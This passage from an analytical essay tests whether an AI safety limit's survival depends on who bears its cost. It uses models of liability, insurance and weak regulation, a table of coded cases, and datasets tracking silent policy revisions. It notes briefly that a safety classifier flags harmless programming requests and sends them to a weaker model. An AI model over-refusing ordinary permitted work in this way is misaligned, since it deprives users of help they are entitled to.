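The classifier was probably an adequate substitute for the order against the technique Amazon found, particularly if other models could already do the same work. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, published on Schneier on Security, that banning one model could at best delay the problem briefly. But the order also kept foreign attackers from using techniques that nobody had found yet, and a classifier trained on a known technique is less certain to stop those. The government published no evidence that would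 settle how much protection was lost.

The new arrangement also shifted much of the burden from Anthropic to programmers. Anthropic admitted that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, so programmers get a weaker answer while Anthropic gets most of its business back. By the reasoning we applied to refusals, this restriction should last longer than the one it replaced.

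### What a law can change for the developer

While a law is in force, it changes what a developer stands to gain or lose by keeping its own limits.

Keeping limit A, our invented block on a feature that fraudsters would use, left the developer $7.5 million a year worse off. Now suppose a law imposes a $50 million fine on any developer that drops the limit. If the developer has a 5% chance of being caught, the fine adds $2.5 million to *L*, and the developer still drops the limit. If regular audits raise that chance to 20%, the fine adds $10 million and the developer keeps the limit, so audits can matter as much as the size of the fine.

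A law that binds every developer also stops customers who dislike the limit from finding the feature elsewhere. If the developer's share of the cost falls from 90% to 10% as a result, limit A costs it $1 million instead of $9 million. That is less than the $1.5 million it already gains from the limit, so it would comply even without a fine. This works only if the law also reaches foreign rivals and downloadable models.

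The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices, compared with 3% for breaches of most high-risk duties. The new bans therefore give a large developer a strong reason to maintain its image filters. The threat of lawsuits can also give developers a strong reason to prevent harms the law does not specifically ban, but it has less effect on a company that could not pay for a catastrophe (the judgment-proof problem).

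### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Legislators also have to choose which companies to regulate. Many AI products come from two companies, a developer that trains a general model and a specialist that adapts it, for instance to summarize doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when a rule applies to one or both. It mentions Colorado's and the EU's AI acts as laws that distinguish between the two.

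In the model, the regulator announces minimum safety levels. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, the specialist adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue. A weak rule is one that requires no more safety than the companies would have reached without it.

We can see the problem in a simplified version that leaves out performance. Each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds *x* points pays *x*²/100 million dollars, so each extra point costs more than the last. Without a rule, each company stops at 25 points, because another point would cost it more than its $0.5 million share.

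| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75m | $18.75m |
| Finished product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20m | $4m |
| Developer's model must reach 30 | 30 | 25 | 55 | $18.5m | $21.25m |
| Model must reach 30 and finished product 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | $21m | $21m |

In the second row, the developer knows the specialist must reach 40 points to sell anything, so it invests nothing and still receives half the revenue. The product complies with the law but is less safe than it would have been without the law. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a rule that makes restaurants inspect all their ingredients, which gives suppliers a reason to relax their own checks.

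The last row shows how a stricter rule can make both companies richer. Each would gain if the other contributed more, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Once the law requires both to contribute, each can invest knowing that the other will too.

Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in a broad class of games with costs of this general form. They find no backfiring when the rule applies to the developer alone. But they have not measured the effect of any actual law, and they treat safety as a single number that the specialist can always raise. In practice, adapting a model can undo some of the developer's safety work, and a specialist may be unable to fix a weakness in the original model.

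In Tsoy's model, by contrast, moving liability between a provider and its customers changes nothing, because the provider adjusts its fee. The revenue split in our example is fixed, so the developer can leave the work to the specialist and still keep its full share. How much a weak rule backfires in practice may therefore depend on how freely companies can renegotiate their contracts.

### When insurers would demand care

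A legislature can also require developers to buy insurance. Because the insurer pays for accidents, developers have less incentive to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents would outweigh this effect.

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, for which it would be liable. A limit costing $30 million a year would halve that chance.

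| Insurance | What the limit saves the developer each year | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million | Drops the limit |
| Full cover, priced according to the developer's own safeguards | 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million | Keeps the limit |
| Full cover at the same price whatever the developer does | $0 | Drops the limit |

Insurance helps only in the middle row, where the insurer can see whether the limit is in place and charges accordingly. The insurer can also make the developer bear part of any loss, monitor its conduct, or refuse to cover it without certain safeguards. But Trout cites critics who found insurers charging too little to win customers, and encouraging companies to tick boxes or hide information.

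Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that hurt third parties, where market pressure is weakest. Insurers competing for a few very large customers may be reluctant to make demands of them, so he favors a single specialized insurer, ideally one owned by the developers it covers. A law would require developers to buy coverage for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and would bar any developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. He doubts such an insurer would emerge without a mandate.

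Trout says that his employer, an AI insurer, did not fund the research. His proposal could also change the politics of repeal. He notes that insurers sometimes lobby for stricter safety rules, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe would have a strong reason to defend a law that prevents one, even if the people the law protects had never heard of it.

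## Does who pays predict survival better than how much a limit costs?

When we apply the same test to the AI cases from the earlier sections, the two explanations do equally well. Each correctly predicts 15 of the 18 decided cases, and their predictions differ in only four.

Few of these cases come with figures, so we have to turn both explanations into simple rules:

- **Cost-only:** a limit falls if its usefulness cost is high and lasts if the cost is low. We call the cost high if the limit takes away a main function, interrupts most work, closes off a market, can hold up training or release, or forces expensive changes to products.
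- **Cost-bearer:** a limit falls if the decision maker bears much of the cost and has little liability at stake, and lasts otherwise. Governments rarely bear the cost themselves, so we treat it as reaching them when organized companies pay and the people the limit protects are scattered.

An outcome is unclear if the limit is too new to judge, or if whatever replaced it may protect people equally well.

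| Limit | Cost | Main payer | Main beneficiary | Liability | Outcome | Cost-only | Cost-bearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots without web access | High | Users and developer | Outsiders | Low | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
| Permission prompts for individuals | High | User | User | Low | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
| Permission prompts for staff of large companies | High | Staff | Employer | Varies | Unclear | Falls | Lasts |
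| Anthropic's promise to pause | High | Developer | Outsiders | Low | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
| OpenAI's promise of safeguards whatever rivals do | High | Developer | Outsiders | Low | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | High | Developer | Outsiders | Low | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
| Google's promises on weapons and surveillance | High | Developer | Outsiders | Low | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
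| Anthropic's two military limits | Low | Developer | Outsiders | Low | Lasted | Lasts (hit) | Falls (miss) |
| OpenAI's training pauses | High | Developer | Outsiders | High | Unclear | Falls | Lasts |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | High | Developer | Outsiders | High | Unclear | Falls | Lasts |
| Anthropic's delays in late 2026 | High | Developer | Outsiders | Unclear | Unclear | Falls | Unclear |
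| Character.AI's ban on open-ended teen chats | High | Users and developer | Teenagers | High | Lasted | Falls (miss) | Lasts (hit) |
| ChatGPT's limits for teenagers | Low | Teenagers | Teenagers | High | Lasted | Lasts (hit) | Lasts (hit) |
| ChatGPT's limit on erotica | Low | Users | Developer | High | Lasted | Lasts (hit) | Lasts (hit) |
| Image limits on Grok and Sora | Low | Users | People shown, studios | High | Unclear | Lasts | Lasts |
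| OpenAI's clause on licensed advice | Low | Users | Developer | High | Fell | Lasts (miss) | Lasts (miss) |
| Anthropic's review rule for health and finance | High | Customers | Developer, people affected | High | Unclear | Falls | Lasts |
| Biology and cyber filters | Low | Users | Outsiders | Some | Lasted | Lasts (hit) | Lasts (hit) |
| OpenAI's approval of new apps | High | OpenAI and app makers | Users and outsiders | Low | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
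| OpenAI's ban on training rival models | Low | Rivals | Developer | Low | Lasted | Lasts (hit) | Lasts (hit) |
| EU high-risk duties | High | Companies | Applicants | None | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
| EU duty to train staff | Low | Companies | Scattered public | None | Fell | Lasts (miss) | Falls (hit) |
| EU duty to register systems | Low | Companies | Scattered public | None | Lasted | Lasts (hit) | Falls (miss) |
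| EU ban on nudification | Low | App makers and developers | Visible victims | None | Unclear | Lasts | Lasts |
| Colorado's AI Act | High | Companies | Applicants | None | Fell | Falls (hit) | Falls (hit) |
| Export order on Fable 5 | High | Anthropic and users | Scattered public | None | Unclear | Falls | Falls |

### The count

Each explanation is correct in 15 cases and wrong in 3, and 8 cases are unclear. Simply predicting that every limit falls would already be correct in 11 of those 18 clear cases.

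The count also depends on how we code cost in two cases. We coded Anthropic's two narrow military limits as cheap, but keeping them put all the company's Pentagon business at risk. We also coded the EU's staff-training duty as cheap, though its total cost may have been high.

| Coding | Cost-only hits | Cost-bearer hits |
|---|---|---|
| As in the case table | 15 | 15 |
| Military limits have a high cost | 14 | 15 |
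| Staff training has a high cost | 16 | 15 |
| Both have a high cost | 15 | 15 |

Our judgment of a single row is enough to put either explanation ahead. How we treat laws matters more. If we counted only the costs that legislators themselves bear, the cost-bearer rule would predict that every law lasts. It would lose three correct predictions and gain one, leaving it with 13.

The best test is a limit with a high cost that the decision maker hardly bears. None of the 18 decided cases fits that description, but two of the unclear ones do: the permission prompts for staff of large companies, and Anthropic's review rule for health and finance. If the review rule is still in force in a few years and customers still follow it, that will support the cost-bearer prediction.

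### Why the count is weak evidence

The two explanations predict different outcomes in four decided cases, and each is right in two. Even if one had been right in all four, a split that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. The cases also aren't independent, because four rows come from one EU law and most of the others come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Famous cases are overrepresented because journalists write about broken promises, but rarely about limits that stay in place or small ones that quietly disappear. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety policies and found many quiet changes. For example, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards, but its announcement did not mention the second change.

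As with the older cases, we knew how these ended when we coded them. Knowing that Anthropic kept its military limits makes it easier to call their cost low. Hardly anyone has measured these costs, so "high" covers both a few seconds' delay many times a day and a halt to training. Nobody has published the developer's share of the cost for any row.

### Four other predictors

**Pressure from competitors** explains OpenAI's clause about rivals especially well, since only a competitor's release can trigger it. It also explains why Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its rivals do. But it poorly explains Anthropic's military limits, which it kept while OpenAI took the Pentagon's business, and the limits on erotica, which Grok already offered.

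Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a further effect of competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, if a limit depends on a test, a developer can weaken the limit without changing the policy by interpreting the results generously.

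Gallagher also cites a July 2024 forecast by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate lower returns. Anthropic dropped its promise 19 months later. The forecast is better evidence than our own coding of that case because it wasn't made in hindsight. But it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, since the promise was expensive and the developer bore the cost.

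**A recent public incident** explains the timing of OpenAI's training pauses and the EU's ban on nudification. The cost-bearer rule can also explain the pauses, through OpenAI's liability, but an incident is easier to observe. If incidents drive these limits, the limits should weaken as public attention fades, even if the legal threat remains.

The arrival of a less burdensome substitute best explains why large companies stopped relying on permission prompts. At Nuro, the burden of the prompts and the people who bore it had not changed when a classifier took over the checking. A substitute also explains the end of the Fable 5 order, which a new classifier replaced, and perhaps the end of OpenAI's approval process, which monitoring replaced.

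**Outside enforcement** explains the clause on licensed advice, which both main explanations miss. Many users ignored the clause, and nobody enforced it against them. The lack of outside enforcement also explains why so many voluntary promises were abandoned. Gallagher gives another example from xAI, which published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, xAI released a model that scored 71.9% and argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model. Zhu found that xAI later replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk.

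Even legal enforcement can be too weak to matter. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a developer has a 20% chance of being caught, each violation adds at most $200,000 to its expected liability. Enforcement can also discourage strong promises. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with the law and left its more detailed commitments outside it. Gallagher's account is not neutral, since it draws on the work of The Midas Project, a watchdog that wants stricter standards.

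These predictors overlap with the cost-bearer rule. Competition raises the developer's share of the cost, incidents and enforcement raise its liability, and a substitute makes the old limit less worth keeping. A study would have to measure all of these predictors to find out whether the rule adds anything to them.

### The White House promises

The closest existing dataset is in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores 16 companies on eight commitments. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024.

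The researchers broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect employees who might steal a model. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using public evidence. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship as of the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

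The beneficiaries in this table are our own coding.

| Promise | Average score | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Outsiders whom fakes might deceive |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Customers and outsiders |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Users and outsiders |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Governments, other developers and outsiders |
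| Attack their own models to find dangers | 35% | Users and outsiders |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | The public |
| Reward people who report flaws | 34% | Developer and users |
| Secure the model's weights | 23% | Developer and outsiders |

Promises that protect outsiders do not score consistently lower than promises that protect the developer. The highest score was for marking AI-generated content, which mostly protects people who never chose to use the system, and the lowest was for securing model weights, which also protects the developer's most valuable property.

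Both extremes are partly artificial. Half the companies make no audio or image models and got credit for marking them anyway, although the other half averaged 84%. On security, the study's summary gives an average of 17% instead of 23%. The difference matches what Palantir's score adds to the average. The study's table gives Palantir 100%, but its text says no company got full marks. The study could also credit only what companies disclosed, and they have good reason not to describe their security in public.

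Comparing parts of a single promise gives more support to the idea that who pays predicts survival. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations, which are more useful to outsiders. However, safety evaluations cost more to produce than product descriptions, so cost could also explain the gap.

The larger problem is that the study measured companies only once. A company that scored zero might have abandoned a practice, never started it, or kept it private. To study survival, we need to know when each limit began and when it ended.

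### Records of changing policies

Several organizations keep the records such a study would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Published company policies*, which lists dated versions of safety policies, including Anthropic's from September 2023 onwards. The Midas Project's Watchtower also logs edits that companies did not announce.

Open Terms Archive covers a wider range of limits, including those in terms of service. Its *genai contrib* collection followed 141 documents from 48 generative AI services between September 2023 and December 2025. For a newer collection, *genai eu*, it checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day. Naidu (2026) used these records in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* and found that large technology companies were collecting more data for AI training. Researchers can look for versions that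 predate a tracker in the Internet Archive, which Amos, Kshirsagar and Acar (2020) used to recover more than a million privacy policies for *Privacy Policies over Time*.

Written policies can't show whether a chatbot still refuses a question. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records their refusals. It can detect policy changes that companies haven't announced. Our definition of abandonment includes non-enforcement, so a study needs this kind of evidence as well as the written policies.

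Zhu's dataset comes closest to what we need. It contains 43 versions of safety policies from twelve developers, seven of which had published more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu followed about 540 commitments from one version to the next. By our calculation from the published counts, about 43% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, 14% became stronger, and 43% stayed materially the same. The figures include some commitments more than once because Zhu traced them through several revisions.

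Companies' announcements did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings, so relying on them would understate the share of changes that were weakenings. Nine times, a company replaced a file without giving it a new version label, so a researcher who relied on version numbers would miss those edits.

AI models did much of Zhu's coding of the documents, and no second person coded them independently. The dataset also doesn't record what a commitment cost or who paid. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a change in a public document may not match what the company does internally.

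### A better study

A study that could separate the two explanations might work like this:

1. Take every limit in a set of archived policies from, say, 2023, including those nobody has written about.
2. Have people estimate each limit's cost, the developer's share, the harm it prevents and the developer's liability, using only information from that time. Remove company names where possible.
3. Have different people record whether and when each limit fell, using later documents and tests of the products.
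4. Record substitution as a separate outcome, and decide in advance what evidence it requires.
5. Publish the method of analysis before combining the two sets of codes.

AI models would make poor coders for step 2 if their training data included news of what happened, and so would people who follow the industry.

Political scientists already study laws and government programs this way. In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell followed American federal programs from their creation. They found that Congress often ended or restructured programs, and argued that it was most likely to do so when its party balance had changed a lot since it created them. An AI study should therefore record changes of leadership too, since a new chief executive might drop a limit whose costs haven't changed. Choosing cases from news and history books would be riskier than following limits from the start.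 Researchers writing for LSE (2015) had to use such sources to list major congressional repeals since 1877, because no government publication catalogues them.

The statistical method is called survival analysis. Its basic quantity is the *hazard*, which *Event History* (2009) defines as the rate at which things end among those that have lasted until then. If 100 limits are in force in January and 20 end during the year, the yearly risk is 20%. If 16 of the remaining 80 end the next year, it is still 20%. A limit still in force when the study ends also provides information, because we know it lasted at least that long.

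Let *p* be the chance that a limit falls in a given year if it has survived until then. Under the cost-bearer rule, *p* should rise with the decision maker's cost, *aC*, and fall with its benefit, *bH* + *L*. Since log(*aC*) equals log *C* + log *a*, we can estimate the effects of cost size and cost share separately:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *k* + β₁ log *C* + β₂ log *a* − β₃ log(*bH* + *L*)

Here *k* sets the general level of risk. Under the cost-only prediction, β₁ is positive while β₂ and β₃ are zero. In the simplest version of the cost-bearer prediction, all three are positive and equal, so doubling the developer's share has the same effect as doubling the total cost. If β₂ is 1, for example, doubling the share doubles the odds of abandonment, so a yearly risk of 20% (odds of one to four) would rise to 33% (odds of one to two). Limits that make money for the developer need separate treatment,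 because a negative cost has no logarithm.

Developers can weaken the same limit more than once, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy. Zorn warns that ordinary survival models can mislead when events repeat, because an earlier event may change the chance of the next. The analysis should also allow for one revision weakening dozens of commitments at once. Zhu's 230 weakenings come from only twelve revisions, so they provide much less evidence than 230 separate decisions would.

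Even this study could confuse cause and effect. Developers may agree to bear a cost only for limits they already care about. The best evidence would therefore come from events that change who pays, or how much liability a limit removes, while leaving the limit's total cost about the same:

- A court rules on Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI. Researchers could compare limits on legal advice before and after the ruling with limits on unrelated subjects.
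- A company brings in the same permission prompts for two groups of staff, but pays one group for the time they lose. The total cost stays the same while more of it reaches the employer.
- A rich company buys Character.AI, so the owner has more to lose in court.

California's law gave developers a legal reason to follow their published policies from 1 January 2026, so comparing changes before and after that date provides a crude first test. In Zhu's data, 78% of the changes to existing commitments before that date weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, and the law's penalties are probably too small to test the effect of serious liability.
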